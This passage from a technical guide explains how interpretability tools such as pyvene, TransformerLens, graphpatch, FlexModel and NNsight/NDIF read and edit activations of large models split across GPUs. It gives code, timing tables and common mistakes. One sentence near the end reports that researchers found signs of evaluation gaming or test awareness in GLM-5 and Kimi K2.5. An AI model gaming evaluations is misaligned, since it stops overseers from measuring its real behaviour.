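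A researcher can also add an edit through Accelerate's hook system. By default, adding a hook to a module replaces any Accelerate hook already on it, including the one that moves the inputs. Passing `append=True` keeps both hooks. Accelerate then runs them in the order they were added, so the edit receives its inputs after they have been moved.

When a script calls `forward` directly instead of calling the module, Accelerate still moves the inputs because its code is inside `forward`, but PyTorch skips the researcher's hook. The model then runs without the edit and without an error message. Clearing all PyTorch forward hooks with pyvene's function leaves Accelerate's code in place, so the model still runs afterwards.

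Some device errors come from the model's own code. In *Multi-GPU inference requires 6 patches to modeling_zaya.py*, trohrbaugh reports that a mixture-of-experts model from Zyphra failed when split with `device_map="auto"`. Six operations worked only if everything was on one GPU. They included the embedding lookup, the step that joins the experts' outputs and part of the KV cache, and each needed a one-line fix. In reply, Zyphra recommended running the model in vLLM instead. When a device error occurs, running the model without hooks first shows whether the intervention is responsible.

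### TransformerLens

TransformerLens, the library used in the "Mary" and "John" experiment, gives the same activations the same names across many models. Its developers do this by placing hook points in the model's code around each value that users may want to read or edit. As *MURANO* (2026) points out, this approach requires separate support for each architecture, which limits the models the library covers.

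TransformerLens now relies on Accelerate for split models. The functions in its `transformer_lens.utilities.multi_gpu` module let a user supply either a device map or a number of GPUs. If the number is four, the library requests a balanced placement from Accelerate, limited to devices 0 to 3. If the user supplies both, the map takes precedence.

Another function finds the GPU that holds the token embeddings, which is where the input tokens should go. It gets the embedding module from the model instead of using the first entry in the device map. In LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, the first entry is the part that processes images, which could be on a different GPU from the text embeddings.

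An older function, `get_device_for_block_index`, calculated a layer's device from the number of layers and GPUs. TransformerLens has deprecated it because it left out "a few factors for multi-GPU support", and planned to remove it in version 3.0. The documentation doesn't list those factors, but rounding can cause errors in such a calculation. With 80 layers on three GPUs, rounding down gives 26 layers each, and dividing the layer number by 26 would send layers 78 and 79 to a fourth GPU that doesn't exist. A calculation from layer counts also doesn't account for memory that other programs are using.

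The recommended replacement, `get_best_available_device`, looks for a suitable device when it is called. A related function for NVIDIA GPUs returns the one with the most free memory. Choosing a device this way is useful for loading something new, but it doesn't identify the device that already holds layer 50, since free memory changes as the experiment runs. Old scripts that used the deprecated function to place steering vectors should instead read the activation's device inside the hook.

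### graphpatch

A module hook can reach only values that enter or leave a module, and some interesting values do neither. Llama's MLP multiplies two lists of hidden values together inside a larger function, and no module outputs the product. A hook can reach the product only because it is the input to the next matrix, which might not be the case in another model's code.

graphpatch is a library that gets round this limit by using PyTorch's compiler to turn the model into a graph of its individual operations. Each operation becomes a node with a name, and a researcher can record or change the result of any of them without rewriting the model. The documentation's example uses the node `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3`, a multiplication inside the activation function of the 18th layer's MLP. It first records the value and then replaces it with zeros for everything downstream.

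The library also works on a model that Accelerate has spread over several GPUs. The user loads the model with `device_map="auto"`, optionally with 8-bit weights, and wraps it in a `PatchableGraph`. Node names don't depend on the placement, so a script can refer to layer 50 in the same way on one GPU or four. However, the researcher should create a replacement vector on the GPU that holds the layer being edited, which is `cuda:2` for layer 50 in the four-GPU example. One example in the documentation optimises a vector that it creates on `"cuda"`, which PyTorch normally takes to mean the first GPU.

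Where the compiler can't handle the Python code in part of a model, graphpatch gives access only to that part's inputs, outputs and stored weights, which is about what an ordinary hook offers. The developers tested version 0.2.3 with Transformers 4.45.2, which is much older than GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5, so a researcher would first have to check how much of a recent model compiles.

Full compilation also requires turning the KV cache off, at least for Transformers models, so the model reprocesses the whole text for each new token. For a 100-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, it processes 599,500 token positions instead of 1,099. Patching the next word after a short prompt isn't slowed by this because it needs only one pass, but studying long answers takes far more computation.

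| | pyvene | TransformerLens | graphpatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to specify an edit | layer, component and position | name of a hook point | name of a node in the graph |
| What it can reach | module inputs and outputs, and parts of them such as single heads | values with a hook point | any intermediate tensor in code that compiles |
| How to use a split model | place sources and parameters by hand | give a number of GPUs or a device map | load the model with a device map |
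| Main limit | developers had not tested it on several GPUs when they opened issue 54 | each architecture needs its own support | full compilation rules out the KV cache |

TransformerLens's multi-GPU loading is the simplest of the three for most patching experiments on models it supports. pyvene is more convenient for trained interventions and for sharing an experiment as a configuration file. graphpatch is worth the extra effort when the value of interest is inside a module.

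### One GPU works at a time

Placing whole layers on different GPUs adds memory but almost no speed. Layer 20 can't start until layer 19 has finished, so while a single batch passes through the model, only one of the four GPUs is computing at a time, and each is idle for about three quarters of the run. The researcher pays for four GPUs, but the run takes roughly as long as it would on one GPU with enough memory for the whole model.

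Moving activations between GPUs adds little to this. A batch of 100 prompts with 15 tokens each has 1,500 token vectors, which take up about 25 MB in Llama 3.3 70B. Even over a 64 GB-per-second link, each of the three transfers takes less than half a millisecond.

Larger batches help because each GPU does more work during its turn, but they don't remove the waiting the way pipeline parallelism does. Engines built for high throughput add further optimisations. Neuronpedia (2026) reports that its own interpretability engine achieves over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on one large model.

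Without changing software, a researcher can reduce the waste by putting each copy of the model on as few GPUs as possible. Llama 3.3 70B fits on two H100s, so a machine with four can hold two copies, each processing half of the prompts. Each copy takes about as long per batch as a single copy spread over all four GPUs, so two copies process about twice as many batches in the same time. But each copy has only about 20 GB left for activations and the KV cache, compared with 180 GB for the single copy, and long prompts or large batches may need more.

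## Collecting a sliced activation, editing it and handing it back: FlexModel

Tensor parallelism avoids the idle time of layer placement because all the GPUs work on each layer together. But a hook inside a layer may receive only a slice of the activation. FlexModel, a Python library from the Vector Institute in Toronto, was an early general solution to this. It joins the slices, runs the researcher's edit on the whole activation, and gives each GPU back its own slice of the result. Choi, Asif and colleagues wanted researchers with no background in distributed computing to be able to write an edit as if the model were on a single device (*FlexModel*, 2023). Coastworth and Choi announced the release that December (*Introducing FlexModel*, 2023).

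The library appears to be unmaintained. Choi and colleagues planned to keep supporting it, but PyPI's *flex-model* page lists only one release, version 0.1.0. The "latest" and "stable" editions of FlexModel's *Demos* (2023) come from the same revision of the code and carry a 2023 copyright notice. The library will probably need some repairs to work with a recent model. Its design is still useful to know, because any tool that edits sliced activations has to solve the same problems.

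### A three-dimensional grid of GPUs

FlexModel wraps a PyTorch model that other software, such as Accelerate, FSDP or Microsoft's DeepSpeed, has already distributed across GPUs. The researcher supplies three numbers: how many GPUs share each layer (the tensor-parallel size), how many groups of consecutive layers there are (the pipeline-parallel size), and how many parts the batch is split into (the data-parallel size). FlexModel uses these numbers to arrange the GPUs in a three-dimensional grid, which it uses to determine which GPUs have to exchange data.

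With eight GPUs and a size of 2 in each dimension, four GPUs run the early layers and four run the late ones. The early group might look like this:

| | First half of the neurons | Second half of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the batch | GPU 0 | GPU 1 |
| Second half of the batch | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |

To rebuild an MLP's hidden values for the whole batch, FlexModel first joins the slices along each row, which gives full-width vectors for each half of the batch. It then stacks the two halves.

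GPUs 4 to 7 take no part in this because they run other layers and hold no piece of this activation, so FlexModel never gathers across pipeline stages to make an edit. It does collect activations from all the stages when a researcher wants to keep them, and stores them in the main memory of the rank 0 process. This transfer doesn't help with copying a vector from an early layer into a late one during the same run. The script needs its own way to send the vector to the later stage.

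FSDP counts as data parallelism here because each GPU has whole activations for its own part of the batch. FlexModel's *FSDP Example* runs LLaMA-2-13B on two GPUs and gives each GPU two of the four prompts. A hook on an MLP output gathers the activations along the batch dimension, and the script checks that rank 0 has activations for all four prompts at the full width of 5,120.

According to FlexModel's *Introduction*, the library supports at most three dimensions of parallelism. It has no setting for expert parallelism, which engineers often use for mixture-of-experts models.

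### One hook call

For each edit, the researcher creates a `HookFunction` with the name of a module, the expected shape of its full activation and a function that does the editing. When the module runs, the hook goes through five steps:

1. **Unpack.** The module's output may be a tuple or a more deeply nested object. The hook extracts all the tensors in it into a list and takes the first, unless the researcher has chosen another.
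2. **Gather.** It joins the pieces along the tensor-parallel axis and then along the data-parallel axis.
3. **Edit.** It runs the researcher's function on the full tensor.
4. **Scatter.** It divides the result in the reverse order, first along the data-parallel axis and then along the tensor-parallel axis.
5. **Repack.** It puts each GPU's piece back where the original tensor was in the output, and the model continues.

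FlexModel needs the expected shape in step 2. Two hidden values on one GPU could be the full output of a two-neuron layer or part of the output of a four-neuron layer. If the researcher gives the full width as 4, the missing values must be on other GPUs. According to FlexModel's *Core*, only the dimensions that differ between the local piece and the full tensor need a number, and the rest can be `None`. The FSDP example uses `None` for every dimension, and the data-parallel size is enough for FlexModel to join the batch.

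A partial sum from a row-cut layer already has the full width, so it can't be detected by comparing its shape with the expected one. A researcher should therefore hook a row-cut layer only after the all-reduce.

Choi and colleagues write that the user's function runs once across all the processes. FlexModel's *Distributed* describes building the full tensor on every GPU along the tensor-parallel and data-parallel axes, which would let each GPU run the function on its own copy. A fixed edit, such as zeroing a neuron, gives the same result whether the function runs once or on every GPU. For an edit that adds random noise, using the same random seed on every GPU is safer, so that any copies match. Building the full tensor everywhere also requires enough spare memory on each GPU for the activation of the whole batch.

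### Editing one neuron on two GPUs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the third hidden value contributes in the small network split by tensor parallelism, and so sets it to zero. If the nonlinearity is a module called `relu`, the code is:

```python
def zero_third(module, hidden, save_ctx, modules):
    edited = hidden.clone()
    edited[..., 2] = 0        # counting from 0
    return edited

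saved = {}
model = FlexModel(model, saved, tensor_parallel_size=2)
model.register_forward_hook(
    HookFunction("relu", expected_shape=(None, 4),
                 editing_function=zero_third))
```

The values on the two GPUs then change as follows:

| Stage | GPU 0 | GPU 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The hook receives | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
| After gathering | (3, 1, 2, 4) | (3, 1, 2, 4) |
| After the edit | (3, 1, 0, 4) | (3, 1, 0, 4) |
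| After scattering | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Contribution to the output | 5 | 2 |
| Output after the all-reduce | 7 | 7 |

GPU 1's partial sum falls from 4 to 2 and the output from 9 to 7, so the third neuron contributed 2. GPU 0's partial sum doesn't change.

An ordinary PyTorch hook would run the same line of code on each slice separately. Each slice has only positions 0 and 1, so trying to edit position 2 would raise an error on both GPUs. Other mistakes produce no error. If the researcher writes the edit as a range, `edited[..., 2:3] = 0`, it changes nothing, because Python treats a range beyond the end of the slice as empty. The output stays at 9, and the neuron appears to have no effect. If the researcher zeroes the first neuron, the code removes both the 3 on GPU 0 and the 2 on GPU 1, because position 0 exists on both GPUs. The output is then 4 instead of 6.

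The last mistake is easy to make in a large model. LLaMA-2-70B has 28,672 neurons in each MLP, so when the model is split across four GPUs, each holds 7,168 of them. Code that zeroes neuron 5,000 of every slice also zeroes neurons 12,168, 19,336 and 26,504 of the full MLP. The output changes, as the researcher expected, but the change comes from zeroing four neurons instead of one.

Editing a single neuron doesn't require a gather, because a researcher can work out where the neuron is from its number, as with an attention head. Neuron 10,000 is at position 2,832 on GPU 1, and a hook could edit it there without any communication. FlexModel gathers anyway, which is slower but leaves less for the researcher to get wrong. Gathering is more useful when the edit depends on the whole vector, for example when it keeps only the 100 largest hidden values. A GPU can't tell from its own slice alone which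 of its values are among the 100 largest overall.

Gathering along the batch dimension also helps with activation patching under FSDP, where the clean and corrupted prompts may be on different GPUs. In the earlier FSDP example, GPU 0 computes the hidden values (3, 1, 2, 4) for one input, and GPU 1 computes (3, 0, 1, 5) for another. After the gather, both are rows of the same tensor, and the editing function can replace the 1 in the second row with the 2 from the first. GPU 1 then continues with (3, 0, 2, 5), and its output rises from 6.5 to 7.5.

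If the clean and corrupted prompts go through the model in separate runs, the script has to store the clean activation in between. The `save_ctx` argument in the code above is meant for this, since an editing function can store a tensor there and use it in a later run. FlexModel's output dictionary is poorly suited because only rank 0 receives the saved tensors, and a second run with the same hooks overwrites them.

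### Looking for induction heads in LLaMA-2-70B

Choi and colleagues tried FlexModel on induction heads, a known type of attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If the text contains "Mr Dursley" and later another "Mr", an induction head attends to "Dursley", the token after the first "Mr", and raises its logit. Earlier researchers had proposed that these heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

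Choi and colleagues split LLaMA-2-70B across four A100 GPUs with FSDP. They drew 50 random tokens and repeated them once to make a sequence of 100. The model's loss should be high on the first 50 tokens, because it can't predict random tokens, and low on the second 50 if it has induction heads, because each token now follows the same token as before.

To find the heads responsible, they measured where each one attends. Every token in the second half also appears 50 places earlier, so the token that followed it the first time is 49 places back. A head's induction score is its average attention to the token 49 places back. A head that always put all its attention there would score 1, while one that spread its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens would score about 0.014.

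The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the search produced 5,120 scores. The candidates for induction heads were in the middle layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, the same search found several in the early layers.

The high-scoring heads are only candidates because the definition requires a head to attend to the right token and raise that token's logit, and the score measures only the first. One way to check would be to zero the highest-scoring heads and see whether the loss on the second half rises. FlexModel is designed to allow such edits, but Choi and colleagues didn't report any.

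The search is also a weak test of how well FlexModel handles sliced activations, because under FSDP each GPU already has complete attention patterns for its own sequences and FlexModel only had to put the batch back together. In FlexModel's *Induction Heads Demo*, the code for this experiment, each GPU processes four random sequences and rank 0 averages the scores over all of them. The paper's other demonstration on a real model, a small tuned lens for LLaMA-2-13B, also reads activations without changing them.

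Ordinary hooks also can't reach Llama's attention patterns, because these are intermediate values inside the attention module. The demo instead attaches its hooks to a module called `dummy` inside each attention block. FlexModel provides this module, which returns its input unchanged and serves only as a place to attach hooks, but the user has to insert it into the standard Llama code. FlexModel can wrap any PyTorch model, but someone still has to edit the model's code to reach values inside a module, much as TransformerLens's developers do when they add hook points.

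Attention patterns also take up a lot of memory in longer texts, because each head has one number for every pair of tokens. At 2 bytes per number, the patterns from all 5,120 heads take about 1.6 GB for 16 sequences of 100 tokens, and would take 655 GB for 16 sequences of 2,000 tokens. A search on long texts would have to compute each layer's scores as the model runs, then discard its patterns.

### The cost of gathering and copying

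Choi and colleagues measured FlexModel's overhead on a simulated model of 32 linear layers of width 4,096. The layers alternate between Megatron-LM's column-cut and row-cut types, with ReLU between them, so the model resembles a stack of MLPs without attention. The team split the model by tensor parallelism over four A100s with fast links, put a hook on every layer and averaged the time over ten runs.

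| Setup | Seconds per forward pass | Compared with no hooks |
|---|---|---|
| No hooks | 0.1237 | 1× |
| Gather, keep the result on the GPU | 0.4016 | 3.2× |
| Gather, copy to ordinary CPU memory | 6.071 | 49× |
| Gather, copy through pinned CPU memory | 2.632 | 21× |

Only the 16 column-cut layers need a gather, because the outputs of the row-cut layers are already whole after their all-reduce. The gathers add 0.278 seconds in total, or about 17 milliseconds each. The next layer can't start until the hook has finished, so the GPUs can't do other work during this delay.

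Copying the activations to the CPU takes much longer. It happens at all 32 layers and adds about 177 milliseconds per layer with ordinary memory. The operating system can move ordinary memory or write it to disk, so the GPU can't safely copy to it directly, and the data has to go through an intermediate buffer. Pinned memory stays in a fixed place, so the GPU can write to it directly, which reduces the copying time to about 70 milliseconds per layer.

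These ratios don't carry over directly to a real language model. The simulated model has no attention or normalisation, so it does less computation between hooks than a transformer would, which makes the overhead look relatively large. But the four GPUs have fast links to each other, and gathering across machines would take longer. The overhead also depends on the size of the activations, and Choi and colleagues don't give the batch size or the number of tokens. They calculated the times from a profiler's totals for individual operations, which can differ from the time a user waits.

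The ranking is more likely to hold, because a link to CPU memory is usually much slower than the links between GPUs in one machine. An experiment that patches one layer needs at most one gather per run and doesn't need to copy the result to the CPU. Saving every layer's activations is slower, but the script can save time by selecting the few token positions it needs while the tensor is still on the GPU. FlexModel sends every activation to rank 0 first, even if another GPU needs it next. Choi and colleagues suggest letting users choose where each activation goes.

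## Sending the experiment to a hosted model: NNsight and NDIF

FlexModel lets a researcher write an edit as if the model were on one GPU, but the researcher still has to find the GPUs, load the model and keep it running. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run the model for the researcher, who describes the experiment with NNsight, a Python library, and sends it to the team's service, NDIF. The service is based at Northeastern University and keeps large open models loaded on a cluster to run users' experiments. In *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, an early post on PyTorch's developer forum, the team argued that open models of around 500 billion parameters would be too expensive and complicated for most people to run on rented machines.

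One of the paper's examples edits three hidden values in an MLP of Llama 3.1 8B. In NNsight it looks roughly like this:

```python
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

`down_proj` is the MLP's second matrix, so its inputs are the hidden values. The edit sets three of these values to 10 at the last token, and the model then predicts a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". `save()` marks the values to return to the researcher. The same code runs on NDIF with `remote=True` and on the researcher's own GPUs without it.

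### The intervention graph

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight records the lines inside the `with` block as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph lists the operations and the values that pass between them.

The model is already a graph of this sort. It has variable nodes, which hold values such as a layer's output, and apply nodes, which are operations (in NNsight, PyTorch modules). Arrows lead from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. The experiment is another small graph with the same two types of node, and two types of arrow connect it to the model:

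- A getter leads from a value in the model to an operation in the experiment, which reads the value.
- A setter leads from a value in the experiment to an operation in the model, which then uses that value instead of its usual input.

In the small network from earlier, the hidden layer produces (3, 1, 2, 4) and the output layer turns this into 9. Suppose an experiment doubles the third hidden value. A getter reads (3, 1, 2, 4), the experiment computes (3, 1, 4, 4), and a setter passes the new vector to the output layer, which produces 11.

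Suppose the experiment reads the output, halves it and writes the result in place of the third hidden value. The output layer can't run until it has the edited hidden values, and the experiment can't compute the edit until the output layer has run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues rule out such cycles. If a getter reads value v into operation a′, and a setter writes value v′ into operation a, the model must have no path from a to v, and the experiment must have no path from v′ to a′. The researcher can still do something similar in two runs, by saving the output of the first, 9, and writing half of it, 4.5, in place of the third hidden value in the second, which then outputs 11.5.

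NNsight can save the graph as a JSON text file, which researchers can share or keep under version control. The file contains no model weights, so it is small even for a large model. To run the graph, NNsight attaches ordinary PyTorch hooks to the modules that the experiment reads or edits. It removes them afterwards, so the next user's experiment starts from the unmodified model.

### A request to Llama 3.1 405B

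NDIF splits Llama 3.1 405B across many GPUs with tensor parallelism. The user's computer never loads the weights. It builds a "meta" version of the model, which has the module names and tensor shapes but no parameters, so that the user can refer to `layers[16]` and NNsight knows what that means. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens when the user submits an experiment:

1. NNsight converts the intervention graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF's web server.
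2. NDIF puts the request in a queue and later forwards it to shard 0, the head process of the 405-billion-parameter model.
3. Shard 0 sends the full graph to every other shard. No shard starts until it has the whole graph.
4. The shards run the model together, each with its own slice of the weights, and carry out the experiment's operations along the way.
5. Shard 0 collects the saved results and puts them in storage. NDIF notifies the user's computer, which downloads them.

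Every shard needs the graph because all the GPUs that hold a slice of an activation have to take part in joining the slices at the same point in the run.

NDIF represents sliced activations as distributed tensors (DTensors), a PyTorch type that combines one GPU's piece with a record of how the whole tensor is divided. When an experiment uses a DTensor, NDIF copies the record, gathers the pieces into a full tensor, runs the experiment's operations on it, and uses the record to divide the result the same way.

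FlexModel makes the same round trip, but the researcher has to supply the expected shape, which a DTensor already stores. PyTorch can also label a DTensor as a partial sum, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe only gathering slices, so editing a row-cut layer's output after the all-reduce is still safer.

The three-neuron edit depends on this gather. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden values. If the model is split across two GPUs, each GPU holds 7,168 of them, so neuron 8,929 has that index only in the full tensor.

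The waiting time depends heavily on what the experiment saves. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a residual stream 16,384 numbers wide. Saving the residual stream after every layer for 32 prompts of 15 tokens produces about 2 GB, which takes 33 seconds to download at 60 MB a second. If the experiment computes the logit difference on the server, it returns only 32 numbers.

### From a recorded graph to running code

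NDIF has since changed how NNsight works. According to NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, NNsight now captures the source code inside the `with` block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses the output of layer 5, the thread waits until the model has computed it and then receives the actual tensor. The model pauses while the thread works with the tensor, and resumes when the thread requests another value or finishes.

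This makes experiments easier to write. A researcher can use an ordinary `if` statement to edit the last layer only when some value in the first layer is above a threshold. That didn't work when NNsight recorded a graph in advance, because the value didn't exist yet when the `if` ran.

The drawback is that the code has to use modules in the order in which the model runs them. A script that saves layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already run by the time the script reaches the second line. The same request would have been valid as a graph, since it contains no cycle. The user can swap the two lines, or put the second one in a separate `invoke` block, which gets its own thread on the same batch. The rule also prevents real cycles, since no code can use layer 5's output to change layer 2 in the same run.

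NNsight can also reach values inside a module. The `source` property rewrites the module's `forward` method so that the user can read or edit the result of each function call in it. FlexModel needed a dummy module to read Llama's attention patterns. With `source`, a researcher can instead print the method, find the name NNsight gave the attention computation, and use that computation as if it were a module.

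For patching between two prompts, a session groups several runs into one request:

```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
        italy = model.model.layers[40].output[:, 4]
    with model.trace("The capital of Spain is"):
        model.model.layers[40].output[:, 4] = italy
        logits = model.output.logits[:, -1].save()
```

The country is at position 4, not 3 as in GPT-2, because Llama's tokenizer puts a start marker before the text. The vector `italy` doesn't need `save()` because it stays on the server. The two runs also wait in NDIF's queue together, only once.

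Code written for one version of NNsight may behave differently in another. In the introduction to *nnsight* 0.6.2, NDIF described a GPT-2 layer's output as a tuple with the activation as its first element, and zeroed a layer with `output[0][:] = 0`. The introduction to version 0.8.4, from November 2026, describes the output as a plain tensor, so `output[0]` now selects the first prompt in the batch. The old line still works with a single prompt, but with eight prompts it zeroes the layer for only the first and raises no error.

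### How long patching takes

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used a machine with four H100s to compare NNsight with pyvene, TransformerLens and baukit, a set of tools for reading and editing activations. Each library patched one batch of 32 prompts of the "John and Mary" type. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Library | Patching, GPT-2 XL | Patching, Gemma 7B | Patching, Llama 3.1 8B | Loading, Llama 3.1 8B |
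|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 | 4.5 |
| pyvene | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 | 5.7 |
| TransformerLens | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 | 20.6 |
| NNsight | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 | 6.0 |

On the two larger models the libraries are nearly equally fast, which makes sense because most of the time goes to running the model itself. TransformerLens takes longer to load a model, probably because it converts the weights to a standard format. It also took almost three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own GPUs should choose a library by its features.

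All three models fit on a single H100, so these figures don't show how the libraries compare on a split model. They also predate NNsight's move from graphs to threads.

The comparison between NDIF and a researcher's own machine covers larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same patching experiment on eight models from Meta's OPT family, once on the machine with four H100s and once through NDIF. The times for four of the models, again in seconds, were:

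| Model | Own machine, loading | Own machine, one batch | NDIF, setup | NDIF, one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| OPT 13B | 6.0 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 1.89 | 0.4 | 2.74 |

They report that NDIF is faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and more, but this is true only if loading time is included, because NDIF has already loaded the model. The patching itself was slower through NDIF at all eight model sizes, by 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for most of them and by 0.85 seconds for the largest.

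Whether NDIF saves time depends on the length of the experiment. With OPT 66B, it saves about 23 seconds at the start but loses 0.85 seconds on every batch, so running the model locally becomes faster after about 27 batches. For Llama 3.1 70B, which took 44 seconds to load, the same calculation gives about 114 batches. An experiment with thousands of batches would therefore finish sooner on the researcher's own machine, unless the researcher can send many batches to NDIF in one session. But running OPT 66B locally at 16 bits requires at least two H100s, which NDIF's users don't need.

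### Petals and Garcon

In Petals, an earlier peer-to-peer system for sharing large models, volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The residual stream travels from one volunteer's computer to the next. To intervene, the user receives the residual stream at the chosen layer, edits it locally and sends it back.

This makes sharing safe, because nobody else has to run the user's code, but it requires transferring a lot of data. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream at one layer is about 8 MB for 32 prompts of 15 tokens. At 60 MB a second, sending it to the user and back takes about a quarter of a second for each layer the user edits. The user also can't edit single neurons or attention heads this way, since the residual stream contains only the sum of their contributions.

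Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of Petals and NDIF on a machine with one A6000 GPU, connected to the user at about 60 MB a second. Ordinary inference took about the same time on both systems when each returned the final activations. NDIF was clearly faster for activation patching because it made the edit and computed the logit difference on the server. Because the test used only one GPU, it left out the transfers between volunteers' machines, which would have slowed Petals down further in normal use.

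Anthropic built an internal tool called Garcon, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues regard as one of the two systems most like theirs. Garcon lets researchers attach hooks containing any code to a model on a remote cluster. Because one person's code could interfere with another's experiment, each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. Ten researchers using a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 8.1 TB of weights at 16 bits.

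| | Petals | Garcon | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the edit runs | user's computer | Anthropic's cluster | NDIF's cluster |
| What the user sends | edited activations | any code | the experiment |
| Copies of the model | shared | one per user | shared |

NDIF's users can share one copy of a model because an intervention graph contains only operations that NNsight recognises, and because users work with a copy of the parameters instead of the originals. The first reason is weaker now that a thread runs the user's Python code. This is closer to Garcon's hooks than to a list of permitted operations, so NDIF has to restrict the code in some other way.

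### NNsight inside vLLM

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote in their paper that vLLM and similar engines were fast but let users see only the generated text. NNsight can now run experiments inside vLLM.

NNsight 0.5.13, released on 19 December 2025, has a rewritten vLLM backend that supports tensor parallelism, according to NDIF's *Releases* (2026). If the user sets `tensor_parallel_size=2` when loading the model, vLLM splits each layer across two GPUs. In the release's example, Llama 3.1 8B generates up to 30 tokens to continue a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. At each token, the script saves the layer 16 MLP's output, the logits and the chosen token.

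That example is easy because it reads the output of the row-cut layer `down_proj`, which vLLM's all-reduce makes whole on both GPUs. The layer's input is sliced, so a researcher who wants to repeat the three-neuron edit should check the input's width before trusting the result. A width of 14,336 means NNsight has joined the slices, but with 7,168 the edit would run on half of the neurons.

In 2026, NDIF extended the backend to models that need several machines, such as Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. Another tool for vLLM is the plugin *vLLM-Lens*, which its developers believe is the only one that supports pipeline, tensor, expert and data parallelism together. It was faster than the alternatives in their tests on one GPU, but they describe it as less flexible than NNsight.

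### Waiting in the queue

NDIF's users share each model, and the server runs their requests one at a time. Each user sees their request move through the stages "received", "queued", "dispatched", "running" and "completed". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured response times with 1 to 100 simulated users, who each requested the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt of up to 24 words. As the number of users grew, the median response time rose roughly linearly and response times varied more.

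The requests in that test were very small. If each took two seconds, about as long as patching one batch on Llama 3.1 70B, the tenth person in line would wait 18 seconds. Sessions are attractive because a user waits in line only once, but a session that trains a small module for an hour would hold up everyone behind it for an hour. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to combine several users' prompts into one batch, with each experiment limited to its own rows.

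NNsight can submit a job without waiting for it to finish, and the script can request the result later.

### Finding mistakes in a remote experiment

A mistake in a remote experiment may appear only after the request has gone through the queue. NNsight can find some mistakes earlier by scanning, which needs no GPU and runs the model with fake tensors that have shapes but no values.

The paper's sample code for training a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B contains an error that a scan would show before the experiment runs. The code sets the probe's width to 4,096, which is the width of the 8-billion-parameter model. The 405B model has a width of 16,384, so the first multiplication would fail. A scan would not show that an experiment edits the wrong neuron or token, because the shapes would still be correct.

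Because NNsight runs the user's code in a separate thread, an error there would normally point to NNsight's internal files, so NNsight rebuilds the error message to show the line the user wrote. It also sends back anything the code prints, so the user can check a tensor's shape or average while the experiment runs on NDIF.

Some mistakes produce no error:

- If a script creates a list outside the remote block and adds activations to it inside, the list on the user's computer stays empty. The script has to create and save the list inside the block.
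- If a script loops over all generated tokens without giving a number, NNsight keeps waiting for another token after the model has finished. It then skips any code after the loop and gives only a warning.

### Which models NDIF hosts

NDIF can host only models whose weights are available to it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name GPT-4 and Claude as models it can't offer. They argue that companies could run the same kind of service themselves without releasing their weights, and encourage them to do so.

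The choice of open models depends on what NDIF has loaded. In mid-2026, NDIF listed the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot" and the 405-billion-parameter version as "warm", which presumably means it has to be loaded before use. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also features gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and elsewhere NDIF mentions DeepSeek-R1 models. Access is free for research but requires a key. Models with restricted downloads also require the developer's permission on Hugging Face. NDIF also offers a browser version for people who don't want to write code.

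These models are all older than GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, where Read and colleagues found signs of evaluation gaming or test awareness. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to try "hot-swapping", meant to make more models available, and announced that users would later be able to deploy any model from Hugging Face. Its website now offers deployment on demand, including checkpoints saved during a model's training, though a model as large as GLM-5 would be demanding to deploy.

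A laboratory with enough GPUs can also install NDIF's open-source server on its own cluster. Its researchers could then share one copy of a model that NDIF doesn't host, without queuing behind outside users. The laboratory would have to do the work that NDIF was designed to spare researchers, but only once for the whole group.

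## Reading and steering a 70-billion-parameter model during tensor-parallel generation

A researcher with four 48 GB GPUs can run Llama 3.1 70B locally instead of sending experiments to NDIF. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) use tensor parallelism to split the model across four NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs. Their system records activations from every layer as the model generates text, and can steer it at the same time. The design is simple and sensible, but several of the paper's numbers contradict each other.

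### The logit lens

The system interprets the recorded activations with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried on GPT-2. A model normally turns only the last layer's residual stream into logits. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is its unembedding matrix. Softmax turns the logits into the probabilities the model would predict if it skipped every layer after ℓ.

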